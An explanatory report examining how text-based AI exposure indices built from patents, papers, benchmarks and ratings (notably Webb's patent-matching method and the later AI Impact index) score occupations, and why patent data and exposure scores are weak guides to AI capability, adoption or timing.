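# What patents, papers and benchmark descriptions can tell us about when AI capabilities arrive

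## What do text-based indices of AI claim to measure?

A text-based index of artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of scores, usually one for each occupation. Researchers compute the scores from written descriptions of technologies, benchmarks or job tasks, or assign them by reading those descriptions, without testing an AI system on the work itself. Economists have built such indices since the 2010s to estimate which jobs AI could change, and some forecasters use them as a guide to what AI will be able to do next. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock estimate that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could help 80% of US workers with at least a tenth of their tasks, and 19% with at least half. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the most widely cited estimate of its kind.

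### Capability, exposure and adoption

One task of a medical secretary is to prepare health or medical documents, such as a referral letter based on a doctor's notes. Someone who asks whether AI "can do" this task may be asking any of three questions.

Capability is what an AI system can do, to a stated standard, when somebody tests it on a task. For example, a clinic could have a system write letters from two hundred sets of notes, then ask experienced staff how many they would send unchanged. The result would hold for that system, standard and date.

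An occupation's exposure is an index's estimate of how far AI could perform or speed up its tasks. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) uses a definition that goes back to *GPTs are GPTs*, in which a task is exposed if access to a current AI system could cut the time it takes by at least half at equal quality. A person or a language model judges this from a one-line description of the task, without timing anyone doing it. In other indices, a program compares the description with text about AI.

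Adoption is the share of workers or firms who report using AI, either for a given task or at all. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked American workers which of their main tasks they regularly used generative AI for, in four survey waves from August 2025 to May 2026. Among those who prepare health or medical documents, 14.6% used it for that task. Bick and colleagues calculated an expected share of 27.8% from the most generous version of the *GPTs are GPTs* scores, using the relationship between scores and adoption across all tasks. The gap was far wider for medical secretaries when counting any use of AI at work, with 16.8% reporting use against an expected 61.0%.

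These numbers do not show whether the index was right about capability, because nobody in the survey graded a letter. An AI system may be able to write a good referral letter even if a clinic forbids its staff to put patient records into a chatbot.

### The chain of inference

A forecast that begins with text and ends with a date rests on four inferences. For the medical secretary they run as follows:

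1. Text is a sign of a technology. Many patents on summarising medical records suggest that software of this sort exists or soon will.
2. The technology is a sign of capability. If the software exists, it can write referral letters to the standard a clinic needs.
3. Capability is a sign of use. If the software can write the letters, clinics will let it.
4. Today's ranking is a sign of the order or date of arrival. Medical secretaries score higher than nurses, so AI will reach their tasks first, perhaps by some particular year.

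A forecaster who cares only about when AI becomes able to write the letter can skip the inference from capability to use. But checking the forecast against surveys of use requires that inference.

Patents can describe inventions that were never built and omit technology that was. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, observe that Michael Webb's 2020 index, which matches the wording of AI patents to job tasks, leans toward inventions that involve hardware because developers are likely to patent them. The index gives less weight to what general-purpose language models can do. Keyword searches for AI patents may also miss relevant patents and include irrelevant ones, as del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) point out in their review of the field, *AI and jobs*.

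The step from technology to capability is weak for a different reason. A technology's description can match a task's wording even if the technology does the task badly. "Prepare documents" matches "document preparation" whether or not the software copies the right dose into the letter. A short task description also leaves out much of what the secretary knows, such as which details a given specialist wants and when to query the doctor's notes. Eloundou and her co-authors acknowledged this problem, writing that it was unclear whether occupations can be broken down entirely into tasks, and that if they cannot, much of the analysis would fail.

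Workers don't always use AI for the tasks it can do. In the simple model of Bick and colleagues, a worker adopts AI for a task only when the gain in productivity exceeds that worker's burden of adopting it, which may include learning the tool or getting around a ban on sharing confidential data. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, calls the mapping from exposure to adoption "far from mechanical" and notes that adoption varies widely among occupations with seemingly similar exposure.

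The last inference, from a ranking to a date, is the hardest for an index to support. A ranking doesn't include a rate of progress, so it can't alone show how many months or years separate two scores. The order can also be wrong. Several early indices treated creative and social skills as bottlenecks for AI, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that generative AI has already begun to overcome them. Lund and colleagues expect even freshly updated scores to remain "signals, not forecasts".

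### What the indices are made from

Each index compares evidence about AI with a description of work. That description nearly always comes from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of the tasks, abilities and working conditions of each occupation. Version 30.2 covers 923 occupations and contains 18,796 occupation-task pairs. O\*NET also includes survey-based ratings of how important each task or ability is to an occupation, which researchers can use to combine task scores into one score for the occupation.

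Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System*, examined 19 core studies of AI's impact on work and found that 16 used the O\*NET database. So when two indices agree, it may be partly because they share this database. They also share its gaps. Lund and colleagues point out that O\*NET has no separate category for the data workers whose labour AI systems depend on, and describes American workplaces in American terms.

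Researchers use four kinds of source for the AI side of the comparison. A program can compare the titles and abstracts of patents with descriptions of tasks. Research papers show where scientists report progress, and researchers can count them by topic or match their wording to jobs. Benchmarks are fixed sets of test problems with a scoring rule, and researchers can link descriptions of what they cover, such as translation or image recognition, to the abilities a job requires. Ratings need no documents about AI, because people or a language model read each task description and judge how much AI could help.

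### Correlation, rank correlation and R²

Researchers mostly check an index by comparing its scores with an outcome, such as adoption, across many occupations. They often use three statistics, which can be explained with an example of five occupations and invented numbers.

| Occupation | Exposure score | Adoption (%) | Adoption on the fitted line (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roofer | 0.1 | 10 | 16 |
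| Nurse | 0.3 | 20 | 28 |
| Teacher | 0.5 | 50 | 40 |
| Software developer | 0.7 | 80 | 52 |
| Medical secretary | 0.9 | 40 | 64 |

The correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. It ranges from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect rising line). Here it is 0.69. Adoption mostly rises with exposure, but the medical secretary is an exception.

Rank correlation compares only the two orderings and ignores the sizes of the numbers. The medical secretary ranks first by exposure and third by adoption, a difference of two places. The developer and the teacher each differ by one place, and the nurse and the roofer have the same rank on both. The squares of these differences add up to 6. For n occupations, the standard formula is 1 − 6 × (sum of squares) / (n³ − n), which here gives 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. If the developers' adoption rose from 80% to 100%, the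 ordinary correlation would fall to 0.63, but the rank correlation would stay at 0.7.

R², or variation explained, is the share of the differences in the outcome that the predictor accounts for. If someone guesses the average adoption, 40%, for each of the five occupations, the squared errors add up to 3,000. Guessing from the exposure scores with the best-fitting straight line, as in the last column of the table, reduces the total by 48%, to 1,560, so R² is 0.48. With a single predictor and a straight line, R² is the correlation squared, so a correlation that sounds high can leave half of the variation unexplained. One real index has a correlation of 0.727 with adoption in the survey by Bick and colleagues, and an R² of 0.529.

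None of the three statistics depends on the overall level of adoption, so halving every adoption figure in the table would leave all three unchanged. An index could therefore rank occupations perfectly in a year when hardly anyone used AI, and a forecaster could not tell from that result whether wide use was one year away or twenty.

### Who relies on the indices

According to Mouchel and colleagues, the OECD, the International Labour Organization, the International Monetary Fund and the World Economic Forum all use task-based exposure frameworks to describe which workers AI may affect. *The OECD AI exposure measure* builds the organisation's own index by mapping its descriptions of AI capabilities to occupations, with the caveat that actual impacts will depend on adoption, regulation and organisational change.

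The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has begun publishing AI exposure categories alongside its ten-year employment projections to help people plan careers. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, in the version of 27 August 2026, sorts 831 occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure. BLS combined three indices of theoretical exposure with two measures based on logs of how people use the AI systems Claude and Copilot. It converted every score to a percentile rank, so the categories compare occupations with one another and do not indicate an absolute level of exposure.

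BLS states that a category is not a forecast of employment or wages, nor an estimate of the probability of adoption, and that the theoretical sources assume AI as it stood no later than mid-2023. This report calls the date of the evidence behind an index its vintage, as distinct from the date on which someone uses the index. A student who consults the table in late 2026 to choose a career for the 2030s is relying, in part, on judgements about AI that were already three years old. The disclaimers are clear, but the setting encourages readers to treat the ranking as a forecast, which the disclaimers rule out.

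Other researchers use exposure scores to look for workers who may need help. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, combined exposure with a measure of how well workers could cope with losing their jobs. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, they found 6.1 million in occupations with low capacity to adapt, concentrated in clerical and administrative roles. Bick and colleagues found that adoption falls furthest below what exposure scores would suggest in these same kinds of jobs. The concern could still be justified, since adoption may catch up, but the policy case for helping these workers relies on exposure scores in jobs where the scores match current use poorly.

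### A guide to AI, or a record of writing about it

On one view, the indices are a usable early guide, because people who know the technology can recognise a task that it suits before many workers have tried it, and low use may only mean that organisations are slow. Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, accept that exposure and adoption differ, but hold that an exposure measure with no correlation to actual use would be of little use. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) is encouraging by that standard. It scored occupations from people's conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, and its scores correlate at 0.73 with the ratings in *GPTs are GPTs*. This is weaker evidence of actual use than it looks, because the Copilot scores come from matching conversations to work activities, and BLS cautions that such measures do not directly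 observe whether workers in a given occupation used AI on the job.

The rival view is that the indices measure writing about AI: what inventors choose to patent, what researchers choose to publish, and what commentators say about the future of work. This concern is strongest when a language model does the rating. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues think that such ratings are more likely to reflect "dominant narratives" in the model's training text than a grounded evaluation of how people work. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) similarly calls for scores that depend on a language model's judgement to rest on outside evidence that others can inspect, and for researchers to revalidate them periodically.

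The indices disagree so much that they cannot all be good measures of the same thing, which gives the sceptics some support. When del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared several, physicists and astronomers ranked highest on Webb's, genetic counsellors ranked highest on another, and data entry clerks were near the top of a third. One index had a correlation of −0.56 with wages and another had a correlation of 0.54. Part of the disagreement arises because the indices date from different years and their makers had different technologies in mind.

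Agreement between two text-based indices would not show what either one measures, because both could reflect the same writing. The evidence has to come from other sources, such as surveys of workers taken after an index was published, or tests of AI systems on the work itself. The answer may also differ between indices. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, the correlation between exposure and adoption across occupations ranges from 0.08 for one index to 0.73 for another.

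## How does an index turn patent titles into a score for each occupation?

Michael Webb, then an economist at Stanford University, built one of the best-known text-based indices. His 2019 paper, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, used the overlap in wording between patents and job tasks to predict which occupations AI would affect. He revised the paper in January 2020, so the index is often dated 2020.

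Webb reasoned that if a patent title and a task description mention the same action on the same kind of object, the patented technology may be able to take over that part of the job.

### From titles to a score

Webb first picked out AI patents with a keyword search for phrases such as "neural network", "deep learning", "supervised learning" and "reinforcement learning". The search found 16,400 patents, according to *How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt*, a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings.

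A program then searched only the titles of these patents and extracted verbs with the nouns they act on. A title like "Method for diagnosing skin disease" would yield the pair (diagnose, disease). The program did the same with O\*NET's task descriptions, turning "Document and maintain records of precision agriculture information" into (maintain, record).

Few pairs would match if the words had to be identical, because a patent title may have "disease" where a job description has "condition". Webb therefore grouped the nouns with WordNet, a database that arranges English words from the general to the specific. WordNet lists disease as a kind of condition, so a title with either word can match a task with the other.

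Next, Webb calculated each grouped pair's relative frequency by dividing its count in the AI patent titles by the count for all pairs. If the titles held 8,000 pairs and 40 of them were (detect, defect), that pair's relative frequency would be 0.5%.

An occupation's score is a weighted average of the relative frequencies of all the pairs in its tasks:

score = Σ (w × F) / Σ (w × n)

Both sums run over the occupation's tasks. For each task, w is its weight in the occupation, F is the total relative frequency of the pairs extracted from it, and n is the number of those pairs. The weights come from O\*NET's ratings of how frequent, important and relevant the task is.

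Suppose, with invented numbers, that a medical secretary has only two tasks. The first is preparing documents, with a weight of 0.6. It yields one pair, (prepare, document), which makes up 0.4% of the pairs in AI patent titles. The second is running the front desk, with a weight of 0.4. It yields two pairs, (schedule, appointment), at 0.1%, and (maintain, record), at zero. The top of the fraction is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.28, and the bottom is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4. The score is 0.28 / 1.4 = 0.2, which means the average pair in the secretary's job makes up 0.2% of the pairs in AI patent titles.

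### Precision agriculture technicians

Webb's example is the precision agriculture technician, who uses sensors, maps and satellite positioning to help farmers manage their fields. Webb lists six of the occupation's tasks. Together they give a score of about 0.24 on his scale, which expresses the raw figures as percentages.

Three of the tasks score exactly zero: keeping records, using farm data to reduce environmental damage, and installing, calibrating or maintaining sensors and guidance systems. The whole 0.24 therefore comes from the other three.

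The counts behind such a score can be small. Brookings reports that Webb compiled 8,000 pairs from the AI patents. If that figure includes every occurrence, 0.24% is about 19 occurrences, and more than half of the 16,400 titles yielded no pair. That would not be surprising, since many patent titles are strings of nouns.

The zero for keeping records means only that no title in Webb's set of AI patents contained a matching pair. Computers have kept records for decades, but a company with a new record-keeping program may describe it in other words, not mention neural networks, or never apply for a patent.

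The program also discards much of what a task description contains. It reduces the record-keeping task to two words, dropping everything about farming. From a long list of equipment that the technician installs, calibrates or maintains, it keeps only the pair (maintain, sensor). A patent on maintaining sensors in an oil refinery would therefore count as much towards the technician's score as one on maintaining sensors on a farm.

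### A share of patenting

The score measures how much of AI patenting is directed at an occupation's tasks. The formula doesn't account for whether an invention works, so patents on twenty mediocre systems count for more than a patent on one excellent system.

The relative frequencies of all pairs add up to 100%, so a forecaster also can't treat a change in a job's score over time as a change in AI capability. If inventors filed twice as many AI patents on every kind of task, all the scores would stay the same. If they filed thousands more on recognising images and the same number as before on everything else, the scores of jobs that don't involve images would fall, even though AI had become no worse at those jobs.

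The score can show where inventors have concentrated their efforts. That may still be useful to a forecaster if inventors tend to work on problems they expect to solve.

### What the index predicted for AI

The leading verbs in the AI patent titles were "recognize", "predict", "detect" and "identify". Brookings lists some of the nouns that went with them, in patents for recognizing faces, detecting abnormalities and predicting a patient's prognosis. Other titles were about controlling things such as traffic or emissions.

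The occupations with the highest scores included clinical laboratory technicians, chemical engineers, optometrists and power plant operators. Their tasks fit the four leading verbs well. A laboratory technician looks for abnormalities in samples, and a power plant operator watches instruments and adjusts a process in response. None of those verbs describes writing, the most familiar use of AI today.

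Webb concluded that AI, unlike robots and earlier software, was directed at high-skilled work. He took the relationship between exposure and wages he had estimated for robots and software and applied it to the AI scores. From this he predicted that AI would narrow the gap between wages at the 90th and 10th percentiles, without affecting the top 1% of earners.

### The historical tests

The best argument for the method is that it seems to have worked on earlier technologies. Webb built the same kind of score for robots and for software, changing only the set of patents. For robots, he searched for words beginning with "robot" or "manipulat" and left out patents in medical and chemical classes. For software, he searched for words such as "software" and "computer" and left out patents that mentioned chips or circuits. He then used US census data to track what happened between 1980 and 2010 to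 the occupations with high scores.

He compared occupations within the same industry, so that the general decline of manufacturing, for example, would not count as an effect of robots. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure to robots was associated with falls of 9 to 18% in an occupation's share of employment and 8 to 14% in its wages. For software, the falls were 7 to 11% in employment share and 2 to 6% in wages. The ranges reflect different sets of statistical controls, which included education and how easily firms could move the work abroad.

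This is better evidence than you would expect from the formula alone. If employment fell in the occupations whose tasks matched the patents, many of the patented technologies, or similar ones, probably worked well enough to use, because employers do not usually replace workers with machines that fail.

Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern over a much longer period. In *Technology-Skill Complementarity and Labor Displacement*, they compared US patents with descriptions of occupations from 1850 to 2010, using the full text of each patent and word embeddings instead of verb-noun pairs. A word embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, here 300 of them, chosen so that words with similar meanings have similar lists. A document about dogs and cats then resembles one about puppies and kittens, even if they share no words.

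For each document, Kogan and his co-authors averaged the lists of numbers representing its words, giving more weight to words that were frequent in that document and rare in others. They then measured how similar each patent's average was to each occupation's. They kept only "breakthrough" patents, the top tenth on a measure that is higher for patents that differ from earlier ones and resemble later ones.

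For example, the method linked a 1905-era patent for making glass sheets with a cylinder machine to an occupational group that includes glass blowers. By 1905 many plants that made window glass by hand had closed, and the wages of blowers and gatherers had fallen by 40%. More generally, from the late nineteenth century onwards, employment tended to fall in occupations close to new breakthroughs. In more recent earnings records, a rise of one standard deviation in exposure was associated with a 1.3% fall in later earnings for the average worker and a 2.5% fall for the workers who had been paid most relative to their peers.

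### Why the past may be a poor guide

These tests used technologies that were already known to have succeeded. Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2023), in *The Potential Impact of AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations*, repeated Webb's tests. One reason they gave for choosing robots and software was that earlier research had linked both technologies to lower employment and wages. None of these studies tried the method on a technology that attracted many patents and then disappointed. Such a test would show whether the score can separate technologies that work from those that inventors only hope will work, which is what someone forecasting AI in 2020 needed to know.

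In their 2021 paper, Kogan and his co-authors needed the patents that other inventors filed over the following ten years to identify a breakthrough. That is reasonable for studying history, but a forecaster in 2020 could not have used this method to pick out the important AI patents of 2019.

Patents may also change more when a technology is young. By 2010, inventors had spent decades finding out what robots were good for, and robot patents reflected much of what they had learned. Webb's AI patents came from a period when the main successes were in recognition and prediction. If a new kind of system changes what AI can do, the earlier titles will describe the wrong tasks, even if the same procedure worked well for robots.

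The similarity score also does not distinguish between inventions that do a task and inventions that help a worker do it, though the two can affect jobs differently. The 2021 paper gives an example of each. A patent for processing loan applications automatically is close to the job of a loan interviewer and seems likely to replace some of that work. A patent for a faster database system is close to the job of a database administrator and seems likely to make the administrator more productive.

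In 2021, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues concluded that their measure mostly captured technologies that displace workers. In *Technology and Labor Displacement* (2023), they split the measure in two. They used the language model GPT-4 to label each task as routine or non-routine, and it labelled about 62% as routine. They treated a breakthrough close to routine tasks as labour-saving and one close to non-routine tasks as labour-augmenting.

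Employment fell with exposure to labour-saving technology and rose with exposure to labour-augmenting technology. With labour-augmenting technology, new entrants earned more, but workers already in the job, especially older and better-paid ones, earned somewhat less. Webb's single score doesn't separate the two kinds of exposure, so his forecast for AI depends on AI replacing labour much as robots and software did.

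The split might not fix a forecast about AI either. It assumes that machines can replace people in tasks that someone can reduce to repeatable instructions. That was a fair description of the technology in the period Kogan and his co-authors studied, which ends in 2016. Current language models write and program without anyone first spelling out the steps, so "routine" may no longer be a good label for the work that machines can take over.

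### Webb's caveats and the Brookings reading

In his abstract, Webb makes his predictions about inequality "under the assumption that the historical pattern of long-run substitution will continue". He also acknowledged that matching words can produce false positives, and gave elevator installers as an example of an occupation that scored too high. He did not give a date by which AI would have the effects he predicted.

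Brookings went further in its commentary, which presents the word pairs as showing, in precise and objective terms, "what AI can or may soon be capable of". It calls the table of leading pairs "something of a Rosetta Stone" for AI's current and coming capabilities. These are claims about what AI can do, but Webb's score measures what inventors patent.

Brookings supports the stronger reading by arguing that patents are predictions of commercial value. Because applicants have to pay substantial fees, it says, their judgement probably tells us more than the opinion of an expert who risks nothing. This argument has some force, since a company that pays to protect an invention presumably expects to gain from it. But the expected gain may be keeping a rival out of the market, and even a product the company sincerely believes in can fail. The fee is evidence that somebody thought the idea worth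 protecting, but it is weaker evidence of what the invention can do than a test on the task.

The commentary also links the pairs to particular jobs through the word "prediction", which covers very different tasks. It says that many pairs involve prediction and that prediction is central to white-collar work. It says it is therefore unsurprising that Brookings' own analysis ranked financial managers, programmers, market research specialists and management analysts among the most affected. But an AI's ability to predict a fault in an engine is almost no evidence that it can predict how a client's staff will react to a reorganisation.

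### What sentence embeddings change

Some of these problems come from matching isolated words, and newer methods can address them. Septiandri and colleagues built an index called AI Impact that compares whole passages. They used Sentence-T5, a language model that turns a passage into a single list of numbers. Word order and context affect those numbers, so "bank" in "data bank" need not match "bank" as a place that lends money. They used patent abstracts as well as titles, because abstracts are more likely to mention what an invention is for.

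The index draws on 24,758 AI patents from 2015 to 2022 and 17,879 tasks in 759 occupations. For each task, the program finds the single most similar patent. If that similarity is above the 90th percentile for all tasks, the task counts as affected by AI. An occupation's score is the share of its tasks that count as affected. Cardiovascular technologists scored highest, at 0.64, with 16 of 25 tasks affected. Air traffic controllers scored 0.52, with 12 of 23. Unlike Webb, Septiandri and colleagues gave every task in an occupation the same weight.

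The cut-off is a percentile, so about a tenth of all tasks count as affected whatever the patents contain, even if every patent describes a system that barely works. With the cut-off at the 95th percentile, 55% of occupations would have scored zero. The index can therefore rank occupations, but a cardiovascular technologist's score of 0.64 does not mean that AI can do 64% of the job's tasks.

Septiandri and colleagues argue that their method finds matches that Webb's missed, citing the three tasks in his agricultural example that scored zero.

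| Task of the technician | Pair in Webb's index | What the closest patent in AI Impact does |
|---|---|---|
| Keep records of precision agriculture information | (maintain, record) | Predicts the condition of soil or plants from measurements |
| Use such information to reduce environmental damage | (apply, information) | The same patent |
| Install, calibrate or maintain sensors and guidance systems | (maintain, sensor) | Checks a vehicle's satellite position against its other sensors |

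The second match is plausible, since the patented system recommends actions to farmers. The other two are doubtful. A system that predicts soil conditions does not keep the technician's records, and one that checks a satellite position does not install or calibrate anything. In both cases the embedding seems to have matched the subject but not the action, which is the reverse of the problem with Webb's program.

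The program linked a patent for planning radiotherapy to radiation therapists, with a similarity of 0.833, and, more strangely, to mental health counsellors, at 0.808, because they too develop treatment plans. A system that learns how to aim radiation at a tumour has no obvious use in counselling, though Septiandri and colleagues present it as an advantage of using abstracts that one patent can match occupations in several sectors. A higher similarity doesn't guarantee a better match either. Operators of computer-controlled machine tools are among the most affected occupations. Their task of changing machine programs matched a patent on recording network settings in a blockchain ledger with a similarity of 0.837, which is higher than the one for radiation therapists.

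To check the matches, two of the researchers independently judged whether the patent was relevant to the task in each of 100 random pairs. They agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But kappa doesn't show how many of the matches they judged relevant, which readers would need to know to assess the matching.

The researchers also point out that their index counts only 1 of elevator installers' 20 tasks as affected, and they treat this as correcting Webb's false positive. Webb's example did not concern AI patents, however, so this case doesn't establish that the new method produces fewer errors of this kind, though it may well do so.

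Changing the method and the set of patents changed the ranking considerably. Management analysts, one of the occupations Brookings considered most affected, are among the 20 least affected in a version of AI Impact that uses patents from 2010 to 2022, as are proofreaders, paralegals and telemarketers. Septiandri and colleagues acknowledge that the patents they used do not capture large language models. This gap, which a better way of comparing passages could not fix, may explain why text-based jobs score so low.

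The choice of patents can change the result for individual occupations even when the overall ranking is stable. When the researchers added patents from China, Japan and South Korea, the new scores had a 0.93 correlation with the old ones. But dredge operators, second from the bottom in the American ranking, were among the occupations newly classed as potentially affected.

The new scores did less well than Webb's when Septiandri and colleagues repeated the tests on robots and software. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure to robots was associated with a 2 to 4% fall in wages, compared with 8 to 14% in Webb's results. The change in employment ranged from a 9% fall to an 18% rise, depending on the controls. The researchers give the 9% fall in their main text, and it comes from the version with the fullest controls, including education and starting wages. For software, both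 measures fell consistently, employment by 3 to 10% and wages by 4 to 7%.

Their regressions also show how little of the variation such a score explains. For wages and exposure to robots, a model with education, starting wages, industry and ease of moving work abroad has an adjusted R² of 0.125. Adding the exposure score raises it to 0.126. The increase is also 0.001 for employment and robots, and for wages and software. Such a small gain is compatible with a real average effect, since many things influence an occupation's wages and employment over thirty years. But the score would have been of very little use for predicting what would happen to a particular occupation.

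## What do AI patents leave out or exaggerate?

An index such as Webb's treats AI patents as a fair sample of what inventors have achieved with AI. Economists debated whether patents are a fair sample of invention long before anyone matched patents to jobs. Griliches (1990), in *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators*, set out the main difficulties: the law does not allow patents on every invention, inventors do not seek patents on every invention that qualifies, and patented inventions differ greatly in quality.

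Surveys reviewed in *What Proportion of Knowledge is Patented?* (de Rassenfosse, 2025) suggest that many inventions are never patented. In the early 1990s, American manufacturing laboratories said they applied for patents on 49% of their new products and 31% of their new processes. Large European industrial firms reported 36% and 25%. Another study looked for patents on products that had won a well-known American research award between 1977 and 2004, and found them for 10% of the products. Clancy points out in the review *Can we learn about innovation from patent data?* that this kind of search misses some patents, because a patent's text need not resemble the product it protects. Even so, Clancy is fairly sure that inventors patent less than half of what they invent.

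Many patents are worth little. Owners of US patents have to pay fees to keep them in force, starting at about $2,000 after four years. Clancy cites a study of patents granted in 1994, whose owners gave up 20% of them at the first payment and almost 60% before the end of the full term. The counts behind a score in Webb's index can be so small that a few worthless patents affect it. Economists often hope that differences in value will average out, but that requires a large sample.

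### When the ranking survives

Patents can still correctly rank kinds of work by how far AI has advanced in them, even when some inventions are missing from the record. Suppose a forecaster who can see only the patents wants to know whether AI has advanced further in office writing or in inspecting factory parts. Developers have in fact built 400 working AI applications for office writing and 100 for inspecting factory parts.

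| | Working applications | Patents if both fields patent 10% | Patents if writing patents 5% and inspection 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office writing | 400 | 40 | 20 |
| Factory inspection | 100 | 10 | 50 |

If both fields patent a tenth of their working applications, the forecaster sees only 50 of the 500 but still gets the order right. With the unequal rates, inspection appears well ahead, although it has only a quarter as many working applications as the other field. Collecting more patents wouldn't help, because the error comes from the unequal rates, not the sample size.

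The order reverses whenever patenting rates differ by a larger factor than the numbers of working applications. In the table, inspection's patenting rate is ten times that of writing, which outweighs writing's fourfold lead in working applications. Surveys usually find smaller gaps between industries. Clancy reports that in the American survey, 8 of 34 industries patented less than 33% of their new products and another 4 patented about 66%. Gaps of that size would reverse the order of two fields only if one had less than about twice as many inventions as the other. However, the survey covered manufacturers in the 1990s, and the rates for AI software could differ by much more.

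A forecaster who knew the rates could correct for this by dividing 20 by 5% to recover the 400, but nobody has such rates for individual AI tasks. Griliches mentions the more practical remedy of comparing only firms within the same industry, which removes differences between industries. Clancy recommends also comparing firms of similar size in the same year. These remedies help show which of two chip makers is more inventive, but they are of little use for ranking occupations, because an index has to compare inspectors with secretaries and so depends on the differences between fields that the remedies remove.

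Some evidence also favours patents. Griliches reports that they track research spending closely when economists compare firms and industries, with a typical R² of about 0.9. Clancy cites a study of 28 technologies that measured progress in units suited to each, such as hours of light per dollar, and found faster improvement where there were more patents. This is about as close as the literature comes to linking patents with capability, and the link is weak. In such studies, 10% more patents usually go with much less than 10% more innovation. And when economists follow the same firm over time, the R² between patents and research spending falls to about 0.3. Griliches concluded that patent numbers are a much poorer guide to short-term changes, which are often what AI forecasters care about.

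### Secrecy and software

A patent application must disclose enough for a skilled person to reproduce the invention. De Rassenfosse explains that this makes patents more attractive for things that rivals could take apart and copy anyway, such as a mechanical design. A company can more easily keep a manufacturing process secret, because it happens out of public view.

A chatbot used over the internet resembles the factory process because customers see the text it produces, but not the data or training methods behind it. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 legal paper, describes trade secrets as the default protection for algorithms and source code, partly because of the shortcomings of patents and copyright. The preference for secrecy extends beyond software. Mezzanotti and Simcoe (2023), in *Innovation and Appropriability*, used US Census surveys from 2008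 to 2015 and found that firms consistently rated trade secrets as more important than patents. But information technology firms put more weight than most on every kind of protection, including patents, so the software industry has not given up on patenting.

US law also treats some software inventions less favourably than others. In *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank International* (2014), the Supreme Court rejected patents on a computerised scheme that used a third party to reduce the risk that one side of a financial deal would fail to pay. The court held that the scheme was an abstract idea and that running it on an ordinary computer did not make it patentable.

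Software can still be patented after the ruling, but an applicant has a better chance if the invention improves how a computer or some other machine works. A system that uses a camera to steer a robot arm is therefore more likely to get a patent than one that does a clerk's job on an ordinary office computer. If applicants respond to that difference, patent-based indices will give work with machines too much weight relative to work with documents. That would be consistent with the lean towards hardware that Steele and Cruz noticed in Webb's index.

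It's hard to say how large the effect has been. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI's share of all US patents rose from about 15% in 2014, the year of the ruling, to 21% in 2023. So *Alice* didn't stop companies from patenting AI, though it may have changed which inventions they chose to patent. It may also have changed how patents are worded, since a lawyer now has a reason to present a scheduling program as an improvement in computing. That would be a problem for any index that compares the wording of patents with that of job descriptions.

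### Who files

The patent data company IFI CLAIMS counts applications from AI developers each year. IFI CLAIMS's *Inventing AI* (2026) gives these figures for 2025:

| Company | US applications | Applications worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 682 | 2,162 |
| Google | 671 | 1,672 |
| OpenAI | 27 | 35 |
| Anthropic | 7 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | none found | none found |
| xAI | none found | none found |

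The counts may be somewhat low, since patent offices publish applications only after a delay, but no plausible correction would close the gaps. Nor do the counts measure capability. If they did, Samsung would be almost a hundred times as advanced as Anthropic, which makes Claude, and DeepSeek would have no capability. Yet IFI CLAIMS itself says that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, built a language model that performed as well as ChatGPT at a fraction of the investment.

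The number of patents a company holds depends partly on its policy. In IFI CLAIMS's press release *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026), the firm's marketing manager says that some companies build large portfolios, some hold a few defensive patents, and others rely more heavily on trade secrets. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, has said that "patents are for the weak". Policies also change. About two years before its 2026 count, IFI CLAIMS had found fewer than five patents from OpenAI, although ChatGPT had already been public for more than a year.

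An index of occupations doesn't need a patent from every developer, though. If Google and Microsoft patent much the same technology that Anthropic keeps secret, a program can still match that technology to the right tasks. It's more important that the patents as a whole represent each kind of AI fairly.

The evidence suggests that annual patent counts did not track progress in language models. Fang and colleagues sorted US patents into subfields of AI and found that the annual number in natural language processing, the field behind chatbots, rose to 7,930 in 2020 and then declined moderately. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Some of the decline reflects a general fall in US patenting after 2020, and a patent granted in 2020 describes work from some years earlier. Still, a forecaster following the annual counts would have seen language patents fall while language models improved enormously.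 IFI CLAIMS found that even in 2025, generative AI made up only 16% of US applications for AI patents, so an index that weights every application equally would mostly reflect other kinds of AI.

### Strategy and subsidies

Companies also file patents they have little intention of using. Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, asked American manufacturers why they patented. Besides preventing copying, the main motives were to block rivals from patenting related inventions, to have something to bargain with, and to avoid lawsuits. Firms in industries such as telecommunications equipment and semiconductors were much more likely to use patents to force rivals into negotiations.

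Several of the largest applicants for AI patents, including Samsung, Huawei, Nvidia and Qualcomm, belong to those industries. A firm that wants patents to bargain with has a reason to file separately on many variations of one idea. Ten patents on variations of one way to detect a defect would then count ten times in Webb's index.

Firms also differ in how readily they patent, for no obvious reason. Clancy cites a study by Mezzanotti and Simcoe in which a firm's size and industry together explained only about 14% of the variation in patents obtained per dollar of research. If a few companies that patent heavily happen to work on machine vision, jobs that involve looking at things will score higher for that reason alone.

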